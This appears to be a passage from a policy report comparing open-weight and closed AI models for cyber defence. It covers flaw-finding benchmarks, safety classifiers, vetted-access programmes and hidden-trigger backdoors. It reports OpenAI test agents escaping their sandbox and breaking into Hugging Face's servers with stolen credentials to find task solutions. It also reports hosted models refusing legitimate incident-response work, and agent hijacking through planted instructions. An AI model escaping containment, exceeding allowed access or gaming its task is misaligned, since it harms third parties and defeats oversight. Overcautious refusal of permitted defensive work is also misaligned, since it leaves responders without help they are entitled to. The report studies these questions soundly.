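1. The model writes a briefing on the file, including where data from outside enters it.
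2. The model looks for flaws with the briefing at hand, guided by prompts that describe common kinds.
3. The model reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and a final review decides whether to keep it.

The table shows how often each model gave the right answer about the FreeBSD flaw in both tests.

| Model | One function, flaw present | One function, flaw repaired | Whole file, flaw present | Whole file, flaw repaired |
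|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open, American) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open, American) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B (open, Chinese) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 (open, Chinese) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (open, Chinese) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | – | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

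Three runs per model are too few to rank the models. But the review stage seems to have helped the smaller gpt-oss model, which raised a false alarm every time in the first test and never in the second. The larger gpt-oss model did as well as GPT-5.4 at roughly a sixtieth of the price per input token.

### What the AISLE tests leave out

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a professional security tester, points out that AISLE's prompts contained hints. The OpenBSD prompt, for example, told models which calculation to consider. In the follow-up, Fort didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again. The essay also notes that AISLE has a commercial interest in the idea that a good system matters more than a restricted model.

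In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep tested models on the same two flaws with less help, giving them little more than an instruction to find the vulnerability in a given file. According to the essay's summary, none of the open or closed models found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep told them which function to examine. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, so it too benefits if models need a good system around them. Still, the closed models failed alongside the open ones, which suggests that AISLE's success was due more to its prompts and review stages than to its choice of model.

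Fort also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and the scan took ten hours and flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. His team used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 most plausible ones, and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them and were still investigating a memory flaw about 26 years old. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100 in model use, not counting staff time.

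That scan ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model. When Fort later gave open models the file with the 26-year-old flaw, the smaller gpt-oss found the flaw in all three of its runs and the larger one in all four. An open model could probably have done the scan, but Fort did not run the whole kernel through one, so he doesn't know how many false alarms it would have raised.

### Why searching a whole program is harder

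When a model examines a chosen excerpt, somebody has already done most of the work by picking one function out of thousands and telling the model which data comes from outside the program. The question also suggests there is something to find. A model searching a whole program has to decide where to look, gather facts from other files and then reject its own mistakes.

Those mistakes add up because nearly all the code is sound. A model that wrongly flagged only 5% of the files in the FreeBSD kernel would raise about 1,750 false alarms, even if it caught every real flaw. AISLE's results on repaired code only partly measure this risk, because Fort counted a run as correct if the model didn't report the repaired flaw, whatever else it reported about the file.

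Some flaws also can't be seen by looking at one part of a program, because they arise from the way several parts work together. The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Web programs have a similar problem. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that models working alone miss up to 90% of the points where such a program accepts requests. Semgrep's product first finds those points with conventional analysis, then uses the model to identify which are dangerous.

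The strongest closed models have done better at this kind of search. The Effective Altruism Forum essay reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, which developers had already scanned with many other tools. AISLE's tests include no result on the scale of the Firefox one, so a defender with a large and rarely examined program probably still benefits from access to a frontier model.

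### Open and closed models on the same tasks

The gap is much smaller for some other jobs. In a benchmark called CTI-REALM, a model writes a rule that searches a company's logs for signs of an attack, and the graders can run the rule to see what it catches. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares 19 open-weight models with seven closed ones. Under the benchmark's usual step limit, the best open and closed models scored too closely to tell apart, and some open models ran out of steps. With a looser limit, open models got the two highest scores, though the paper claims only that they match closed models. One open model matched the best closed ones at a small fraction of their cost.

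A gap that small hardly matters to a team that writes such rules. The team's logs also often contain data it does not want to send to anyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, treats equal benchmark scores as only one consideration, along with how long defenders must wait for an exception when a provider blocks legitimate work.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports an even better result for an open-weight model, this time at finding flaws. For $4.29 a run, the model beat Mythos on both precision (the share of a model's reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the real flaws that it reports). Mythos had a precision of 80% and a recall of 13.9%. If the recall figure covers the 144 flaws that people had confirmed, Mythos found 20 of them and raised about five false alarms. An older Claude model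 matched Mythos's precision and found 69% more flaws.

Semgrep's test is weak evidence that the open model is better. Semgrep used an AI judge to score Mythos and an exact-matching program to score the others, and it ran Mythos inside a product that looks for a wider range of flaws. The test does show that the strongest model, in a general-purpose product, can miss most of the flaws in a particular set.

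The price of a run is also a small part of the cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that buyers should compare the total cost of reaching a given quality, including the work of checking results. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to dismiss a false alarm, that false alarm costs about as much as 23 runs at $4.29 each. The paper therefore argues that the most credible near-term use of open models is as parts of a larger system, for tasks such as filtering code before a stronger model reads it, drafting patches, writing tests, and analysing private code that cannot leave the organisation.

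Repairs need just as much checking. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested open and closed models on five software environments that had never been public, so the models could not have seen the flaws in training. In 92 of 524 checks, or about 18%, a different attack succeeded after a repair had stopped the first one. The checks were not independent, so this failure rate is rough. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three, so the results show no general advantage for defence.

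### Security models built on American weights

A company that has a model's weights can also train it specifically for security work. In 2025, Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on a large collection of security documents, such as descriptions of known flaws and reports on attackers' methods. Cisco published the new weights, so a security team can fine-tune the model on its own records.

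Cisco reported that on some security tests the model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large. Those tests mostly measure knowledge, for example by asking a model to match the description of a flaw to its standard category. Such matching is useful for triage (sorting incoming reports by type and urgency), but it is much easier than finding or repairing flaws in a large program. GPT-4o mini, the closed model in the comparison, was also small and is now old.

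### How an open safety classifier works

Defenders also have to find harmful messages, either on an ordinary website or in the traffic to and from an AI model. A classifier is a model that sorts such messages. Meta published the first version of Llama Guard in December 2023, based on Llama 2, and has since built new versions on later models. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models. Both work in roughly the same way:

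1. The operator writes a policy that describes what to flag and what to allow.
2. Software gives the classifier the policy together with a message.
3. The classifier returns a judgement. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of harm, while gpt-oss-safeguard first writes out its reasoning, which staff can read.
4. The operator's software acts on the judgement, for example by blocking the message or sending it to a person.

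An email company might have a policy of flagging requests for help getting into another person's account and allowing questions about recovering one's own. A customer who has lost her phone and asks how to log in should pass, and one who wants to read his ex-wife's email should be flagged. The company can change the policy by editing the text, without training a new model.

Many messages are less clear, so the operator may want a score instead of a yes or no. With Llama Guard, software can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as the score. The operator sets a threshold and flags every message above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

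The right threshold depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are. If b is the share of messages that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged messages that are harmful = cb / (cb + f(1 − b)).

A hypothetical service receives a million messages a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. The catch and false-alarm rates below are invented.

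| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 95%, f = 2%) | 950 of 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Medium (c = 90%, f = 1%) | 900 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| High (c = 60%, f = 0.05%) | 600 of 1,000 | about 500 | 55% |

At the medium threshold, the classifier correctly passes 99% of harmless messages, yet 11 of every 12 messages it flags are harmless. Blocking every flagged message would annoy almost 10,000 people a day, and having staff review each one for two minutes would take about 360 hours a day. At the high threshold, the review takes less than 40 hours a day, but 400 harmful messages get through. Many operators would do better with two stages, in which a fast classifier flags generously and a slower one checks the flagged messages.

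OpenAI reported that both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly better than the company's much larger GPT-5 in an internal test that required models to apply several policies at once. It also warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still do better on complex risks, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. A small open model can therefore compete with a large closed one on this task, though the evidence comes from the developer.

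The classifier helps operators who want to filter messages and need to keep them private, but a criminal running an open model on his own machine can leave it out.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter, to build and share open tools for securing software and AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) names 37 founding members, and Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 100, including Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members have mostly offered software that surrounds a model.

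| Contribution | Purpose | Status in the launch announcements |
|---|---|---|
| NOOA (Nvidia) | A research framework that makes AI agents easier to test, trace and audit | Code available on GitHub |
| Grok Build (SpaceXAI) | An AI coding agent | Code published |
| Safetensors (Hugging Face) | A file format for weights that cannot run hidden code when someone opens it | Already in use before the Alliance |
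| SPIFFE/SPIRE (HPE is a contributor) | A way for AI agents and other software to prove their identity | Already in use before the Alliance |
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | Digitally signed patches for open-source software | Described, without test results |
| MDASH (Microsoft) | Several AI agents that search for flaws and debate whether they are real | Described, without test results |
| Models, weights and data (Nvidia) | Material for new security tools | Promised in general terms |
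| Grok model weights (SpaceXAI) | General use and research | Planned |

SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists mostly the same tools. None of the three accounts gives a success rate, a false-alarm rate or a cost for any of them. These figures matter less for Safetensors, whose protection comes from what the file format allows, than for any other tool. They matter most for MDASH, because finding real flaws without too many false alarms proved difficult in the AISLE and Semgrep tests.

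The Linux Foundation writes that systems of several smaller models have often outperformed larger frontier models in recent evaluations, but it doesn't name the evaluations. NVIDIA's one concrete example of an open model doing defensive work is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, where the model was Chinese.

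## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face has published the fullest account of a defender relying on an open-weight model after a real attack. AI agents broke into its servers over a weekend in July 2026. After commercial models refused to analyse the attack, its staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Supporters of open weights have since cited the case, including Nvidia at the launch of its Open Secure AI Alliance.

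### How the agents got in

The attack began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) explains that it ran the test without the filters that limit such work in its products because it wanted to know the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, running commands and using software on their own. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

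According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents escaped their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages, and from 8 July they could reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks and went looking for them. They first used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then exploited flaws in the system that processes uploaded datasets.

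Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to an internal cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to controlling parts of several clusters.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym.

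### Detection, and the refusals

Hugging Face collects records of its machines' activity and uses a language model to sort them, so that staff see likely attacks instead of a flood of routine alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company credits this system with first detecting the attack by connecting several signals.

Hugging Face was late to connect the signs of the attack. Several security tools raised alerts while it was under way, but none was marked as urgent enough for anyone to put them together, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

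To find out what the agents had done, staff sent the attack logs to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands and harmful code. Hugging Face at first did not name the models, but Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The case is therefore evidence about only one company's models, which still seem to have done some of the analysis.

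The team then switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). They ran a compressed version, published under Nvidia's name, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

### What GLM-5.2 did

The company's later account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints, explains where the evidence came from. The agents had taken over an outside machine, hosted by a third party, and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from that machine. The investigation then had four main parts:

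1. Staff matched the logs to individual commands and to Hugging Face's own records.
2. GLM-5.2 helped decode the material that the agents had split up and encrypted.
3. Analysis agents running on the model rebuilt the order of events and listed the credentials that the attackers had touched.
4. The same analysis separated real damage from decoy activity.

The resulting record contained about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, sorted into about 6,280 groups. The company needed to decode the logs to know which credentials to cancel. According to noze, a plain search of the logs revealed only a quarter as many secrets as the investigators found after reproducing the agents' key.

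Hugging Face says that the model let it do in hours what would usually take days. This is plausible, since spending one minute on each action would take one person about 290 hours, or ten people almost four working days. But the estimate is the company's own, and "hours" can only describe the first reconstruction, because staff were still working out on 16 July whether the attack had affected customers' data, and the detailed timeline took until 27 July.

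News reports gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes the model as helping to rein in the agent, and Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack. In its disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the log analysis and does not name the model behind its detection system.

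### Whose agents they were

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who had attacked it or which model they had used. It suggested that the attacker had used either a closed model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first that OpenAI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd behaviour in OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

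OpenAI could have known sooner. On 27 June, a security tool had alerted the company to agents scanning its research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part. Both were closed models whose safeguards OpenAI had deliberately reduced. Hugging Face had not considered this possibility in either of its guesses.

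Outsiders have checked the attack more closely than the defence. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. The credentials and server name found on both sides are good evidence that Hugging Face's investigation was accurate. Nobody outside Hugging Face appears to have measured how much GLM-5.2 contributed to that accuracy.

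### What one case can support

By running a capable model itself, Hugging Face completed urgent work that hosted models had refused. The logs contained working credentials, and doing the work in-house kept both those and the attackers' data on the company's systems. This would have been a benefit even if the hosted models had not refused.

The incident is much weaker evidence for promoting American models than for the value of open weights in general. GLM-5.2 was Chinese and already available, so the defensive work would have gone the same way if no American company had ever published a model. An American open model might have done as well, but Hugging Face did not report testing one. An organization that cannot use Chinese software would have needed an American model, but this incident does not show how often that need arises.

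The case does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers. The attack did not involve an open model, so there is no harm from one to weigh against the benefit. Hugging Face was also an unusual defender because it has staff who work with large models every day and the chips to run them, while a hospital under attack may have neither.

Much of the damage had ordinary causes that no log-reading model would have fixed. noze points to a shared account that a configuration error had given administrator rights in several clusters. Correcting that error beforehand would probably have limited the intrusion more than any analysis afterwards.

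Some people drew stronger conclusions at the time. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders cannot have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident, and that open models let them work without asking permission. His business depends on open models, and he had earlier opposed restrictions on them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

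Yet the same administration had pushed for those limits. Forlini reports that in June it used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about the model's safeguards. This gave both developers good reason to err on the side of refusing requests. The government can therefore affect how often closed models refuse defenders' requests, and changing its demands on developers may be a quicker remedy than promoting open models.

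Hugging Face was more careful than many who cited it. It wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It shared its experience with the providers and advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

### Why filters block the people they should help

A filter that reads only the text of a request has almost no way to tell attackers from responders. An attacker who wants help with a piece of harmful code and a responder who wants to understand it may send exactly the same code. The responder can explain who she is, but an attacker can falsely claim to be a responder. CNA reports that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence.

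Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the difficulty precise:

odds that the sender is an attacker, given the text = odds before reading it × (chance that an attacker sends this text / chance that a defender does).

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a given text, reading it doesn't help a filter tell them apart. If, to use invented numbers, one in ten people who send such code means harm, the odds that a sender is an attacker are still 1 to 9 after the filter reads the message. The provider can refuse all ten and turn away nine defenders, or help all ten and assist one attacker. A better filter would improve on this only if it could find something in the message that distinguishes the two groups.

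A provider can lower the odds that a request comes from an attacker by checking who sent it. If there is one attacker for every nine defenders, and the checks approve 90% of defenders and 1% of attackers, approved users will include one attacker for every 810 defenders. The provider can then relax its filter for approved users at much lower risk. The 10% of defenders who fail the checks still face the stricter filter, as does anyone who has not yet applied.

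This is the reasoning behind vetted access. The financial analyst Shrenik Kothari similarly told CNA that American laboratories should move from refusing everyone alike to "controlled capability allocation".

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Anthropic's Glasswing

OpenAI already had such a programme when the attack happened. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April. Individuals applied through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff. The least restricted level was at first open only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. In its May description of the programme, OpenAI said that safeguards would still block approved users from activity such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

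OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face as a member on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. That may have been faster than usual, since OpenAI had caused the emergency and had its own reasons to help.

On 10 August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists incident response and malware analysis among the uses of Blue. Hugging Face had needed to do both. The table shows the terms on OpenAI's help page at the end of November.

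| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Ordinary users | Approved adults, companies and governments | Approved businesses |
| Main purpose | Writing and reviewing secure code | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, research on flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
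| GPT-6 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Models trained for cyber work | No | No | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI says that approval is not automatic and that no purchase guarantees it, and it gives no time limit for a decision. After approval, an administrator must switch on access for particular people or projects, which OpenAI warns can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Members must also verify their identity and, since September, use hardware security keys. Completing these steps beforehand limits the delay in an emergency to minutes, but a company that applies during an attack may get its answer too late.

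Blue also offers less than its description suggests. A company with only Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and some GPT-6 models, but not from the newest ones. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, a news article on the August launch, reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of security requests under standard access and about 2% under Blue, compared with 57.3% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. If those requests were for the offensive work that OpenAI reserves for Red, OpenAI intended the low figure, and it reveals little about how Blue would handle a company's attack logs. A fair test would send logs from real incidents through each tier and count the refusals.

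Anthropic's counterpart is Project Glasswing, the programme behind the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April. It aims to repair software before attacks happen, so it is more useful for prevention than for emergencies. Companies outside the programme have to rely on Anthropic's general models, the kind that refused to process Hugging Face's logs. According to CNA, Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model.

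### What vetted access cannot supply

Better vetting could solve the problem of refusals for most established companies. Some needs would remain.

The clearest advantage of an open-weight model is that data can stay in house. A user of a hosted model has to send it the evidence, which after a break-in may include working passwords and customers' records. Daybreak approval does not by itself include zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store what customers send. Even with that arrangement, the data leave the company. Some organisations could accept this, especially if they cancelled the stolen credentials first, but others have contracts or laws that forbid it.

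A provider may also be unavailable when a defender needs it, or may have changed its terms, as OpenAI did several times in 2026 for this programme. Buying through another company helps somewhat. Amazon's cloud service offers a model for each Daybreak tier, so a failure of OpenAI's own service need not cut off every customer, though customers still need OpenAI's approval.

The provider of a hosted model may also be the source of the attack, which would have seemed far-fetched before July. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models, it would have sent its evidence, including the name of an OpenAI server, to the company whose agents had broken in. OpenAI cooperated once it understood what had happened, and there is no sign that it would have misused the logs. But a victim should not have to rely on the provider's good conduct, and for a week after the attack nobody at OpenAI knew that the company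 had a conflict of interest. A rival's hosted model would have avoided this conflict, provided that it accepted the logs.

Members of the programme may use Daybreak only on systems and data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to analyse. Hugging Face's reconstruction depended on logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. It is unclear whether this rule covers such logs, and a responder in a hurry would not want to wait for a ruling.

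Defenders can also keep confidential material on an open model they run themselves and use vetted access to a stronger closed model to search their code for flaws. The open model can then trail the frontier as long as it is good enough at reading logs. The best open and closed models differed little at this kind of work in the tests of log-searching rules.

### Other cases

Few other documented cases exist. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports the closest one in its opening letter. The letter writer's team asked two coding agents, one running on Fable 5 and the other on GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of its own open-source project. One agent stopped early, the other proposed handing the job to a less capable model, and the team switched tools. This supports the complaint that safeguards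 block legitimate work, but the job was a routine review with no attacker and no deadline.

Reports of attacks are easier to find than reports of defence. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, but Forlini's account mentions no defender using an open model. Hugging Face published what appears to be the only detailed public account from 2025 and 2026 of an organisation using an open-weight model to investigate a live intrusion after hosted models had refused.

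Such use may be more common than the few published cases suggest. Companies seldom publish how they investigated a break-in, and one that analysed its logs with a model on its own machines would have little reason to announce it. A company whose hosted model did the work without refusing any requests would not make the news either. The published cases therefore can't show how often safeguards block defenders' work, or how often an open model solves the problem. Security firms that handle hundreds of break-ins a year could measure both by recording which models their staff tried, which requests the models refused, and how long the refusals delayed the work.

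## What American models add when Chinese open models are available

Hugging Face could use a Chinese model, and so can nearly anyone else with the hardware to run one. This limits how much another American release can add to research or defence. It also limits the added danger, since criminals can download the same Chinese models. Promoting American models is therefore easiest to justify where they give researchers and defenders something that Chinese models don't, and that attackers have little use for.

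### How a substitute affects both sides

For a given user and task, the value that a release adds is

added value = usefulness of the best model the user can get with the release − usefulness of the best model the user can get without it.

Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 80 out of 100 on some task and the best American one scores 60. A new American model would then add the following:

| User | Gain if the new model scores 75 | Gain if the new model scores 90 |
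|---|---|---|
| Researcher free to use any model | 0 | 10 |
| Criminal | 0 | 10 |
| Agency barred from using Chinese models | 15 | 30 |

The model that scores 75 helps only the agency, while the one that scores 90 helps everyone, including the criminal. The Action Plan called for leading American open models, and if promotion achieved that goal, new American releases would no longer be nearly harmless.

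A real model's ability varies by task. An American model could be better than Chinese models at reading logs and worse at breaking into networks, which would favour defenders. The agency would gain less if it could do the same work on a closed model.

Chinese open models improved quickly at cyber tasks in 2026. In July, AISI found that neither of the Chinese models it tested came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on these tasks. By September, an American frontier developer had reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). That developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. If the comparison is right, an American open model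 would have to be very strong to give hackers anything new.

### American and Chinese models in comparative tests

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The table gives the main results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

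| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability in software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model, across 13 benchmarks |
| Compliance with plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the American models |
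| Agent hijacking | Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models |
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models |

CAISI defines agent hijacking as planting malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will read, so that the agent does something harmful. In the DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details, all in a simulated environment.

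Resistance to hijacking helps defenders without helping attackers. When a security team has an agent examine an intruder's files, the agent reads text that an attacker wrote, so the team is safer if the agent ignores instructions in that text. Resistance to jailbreaks is worth much less in an open model from any country. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well it withstands jailbreak prompts.

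It is unclear how much of this advantage American open models share. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss was open, and NIST's summary gives combined figures for the group. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so its tests did not include any filters in DeepSeek's own service. The public can use GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through hosted services, whose safeguards may explain some of the difference. The DeepSeek models are also old now, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had tested.

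CAISI had an institutional reason to find American models ahead. The Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But some of CAISI's methods guard against unfair comparisons. When it later tested DeepSeek V4, it first reproduced the developer's score on a science benchmark to rule out mistakes in its setup. It concluded that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by about eight months, but the American frontier consists of closed models.

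The same limitation applies to CAISI's work on Moonshot's Kimi models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their developers' safeguards switched off. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting this work. CAISI also found that the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when prompted in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an English-speaking security team might hardly notice the censorship.

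Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the highest American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking cited by the House committees, behind six Chinese ones. American open models thus appear to trail on general ability, and any advantage in resisting hijacking has to make up for that.

Chinese models also did well in a private test from November 2026. A Security, an Israeli company, had AI agents look for flaws it had planted in newly built web applications. It ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI three times each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once. None of the closed models beat either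 result, and they cost $9.54 to $31.85 per flaw.

A Security ran all the models in its own system of agents, which may suit some models better than others, and left part of the cost of a full scan out of its figures. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned lead more often than the others. That could be a problem for a defender who has permission to test only certain machines, though it would not matter to an attacker. The company did not test an American open model, so a team that is not allowed to use Chinese software learns little from these results.

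Whether American or Chinese models are cheaper depends heavily on how cost is measured. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that hosted American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. But CAISI found that one American model cost less than DeepSeek in 2025 to reach a similar level of performance. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more overall if it needs many more tokens to finish a job.

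### Political prompts and insecure code

A model's average score can hide poor performance on particular subjects. CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive prompts make a model write less secure code. A tester can isolate such an effect by giving a model the same programming task with and without an irrelevant sensitive detail, then comparing how often the code has security flaws. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite independent researchers who found this effect in some Chinese models. CrowdStrike profits when companies worry about software security, but other researchers can repeat such a test on any open model.

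The effect may not be intentional. It could instead be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. A developer that trained its model to avoid or condemn certain political subjects might have inadvertently made it write less careful code when those subjects came up. To see whether the problem is specific to Chinese models, researchers would need to test American models in the same way on subjects they handle cautiously.

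### Why nobody can rule out a hidden trigger

A developer could also do this on purpose. In 2025 testimony for the House Science Committee, Fist warned that American organisations might deploy DeepSeek-based agents containing a hidden trigger. He cited work by Anthropic showing that developers can train a model to behave normally until some condition is met, such as a certain date or signs that it is running on an American organisation's network.

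Testing can't rule this out because there are too many possible inputs. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than 300 billion years. Testers can check likely triggers, such as dates and the names of agencies, but anyone who planted a trigger would have had good reason to choose an unlikely one.

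Having the weights isn't enough to find a hidden trigger. The weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and Turner's experiments with LoRA showed that a very small change to one weight matrix can alter a model's behaviour broadly. An inspector could compare the model with a clean earlier version, but none would exist if the developer had planted the trigger from the start, which is possible. Sparse autoencoders will probably have no feature for the trigger if the text used to train them never contained it.

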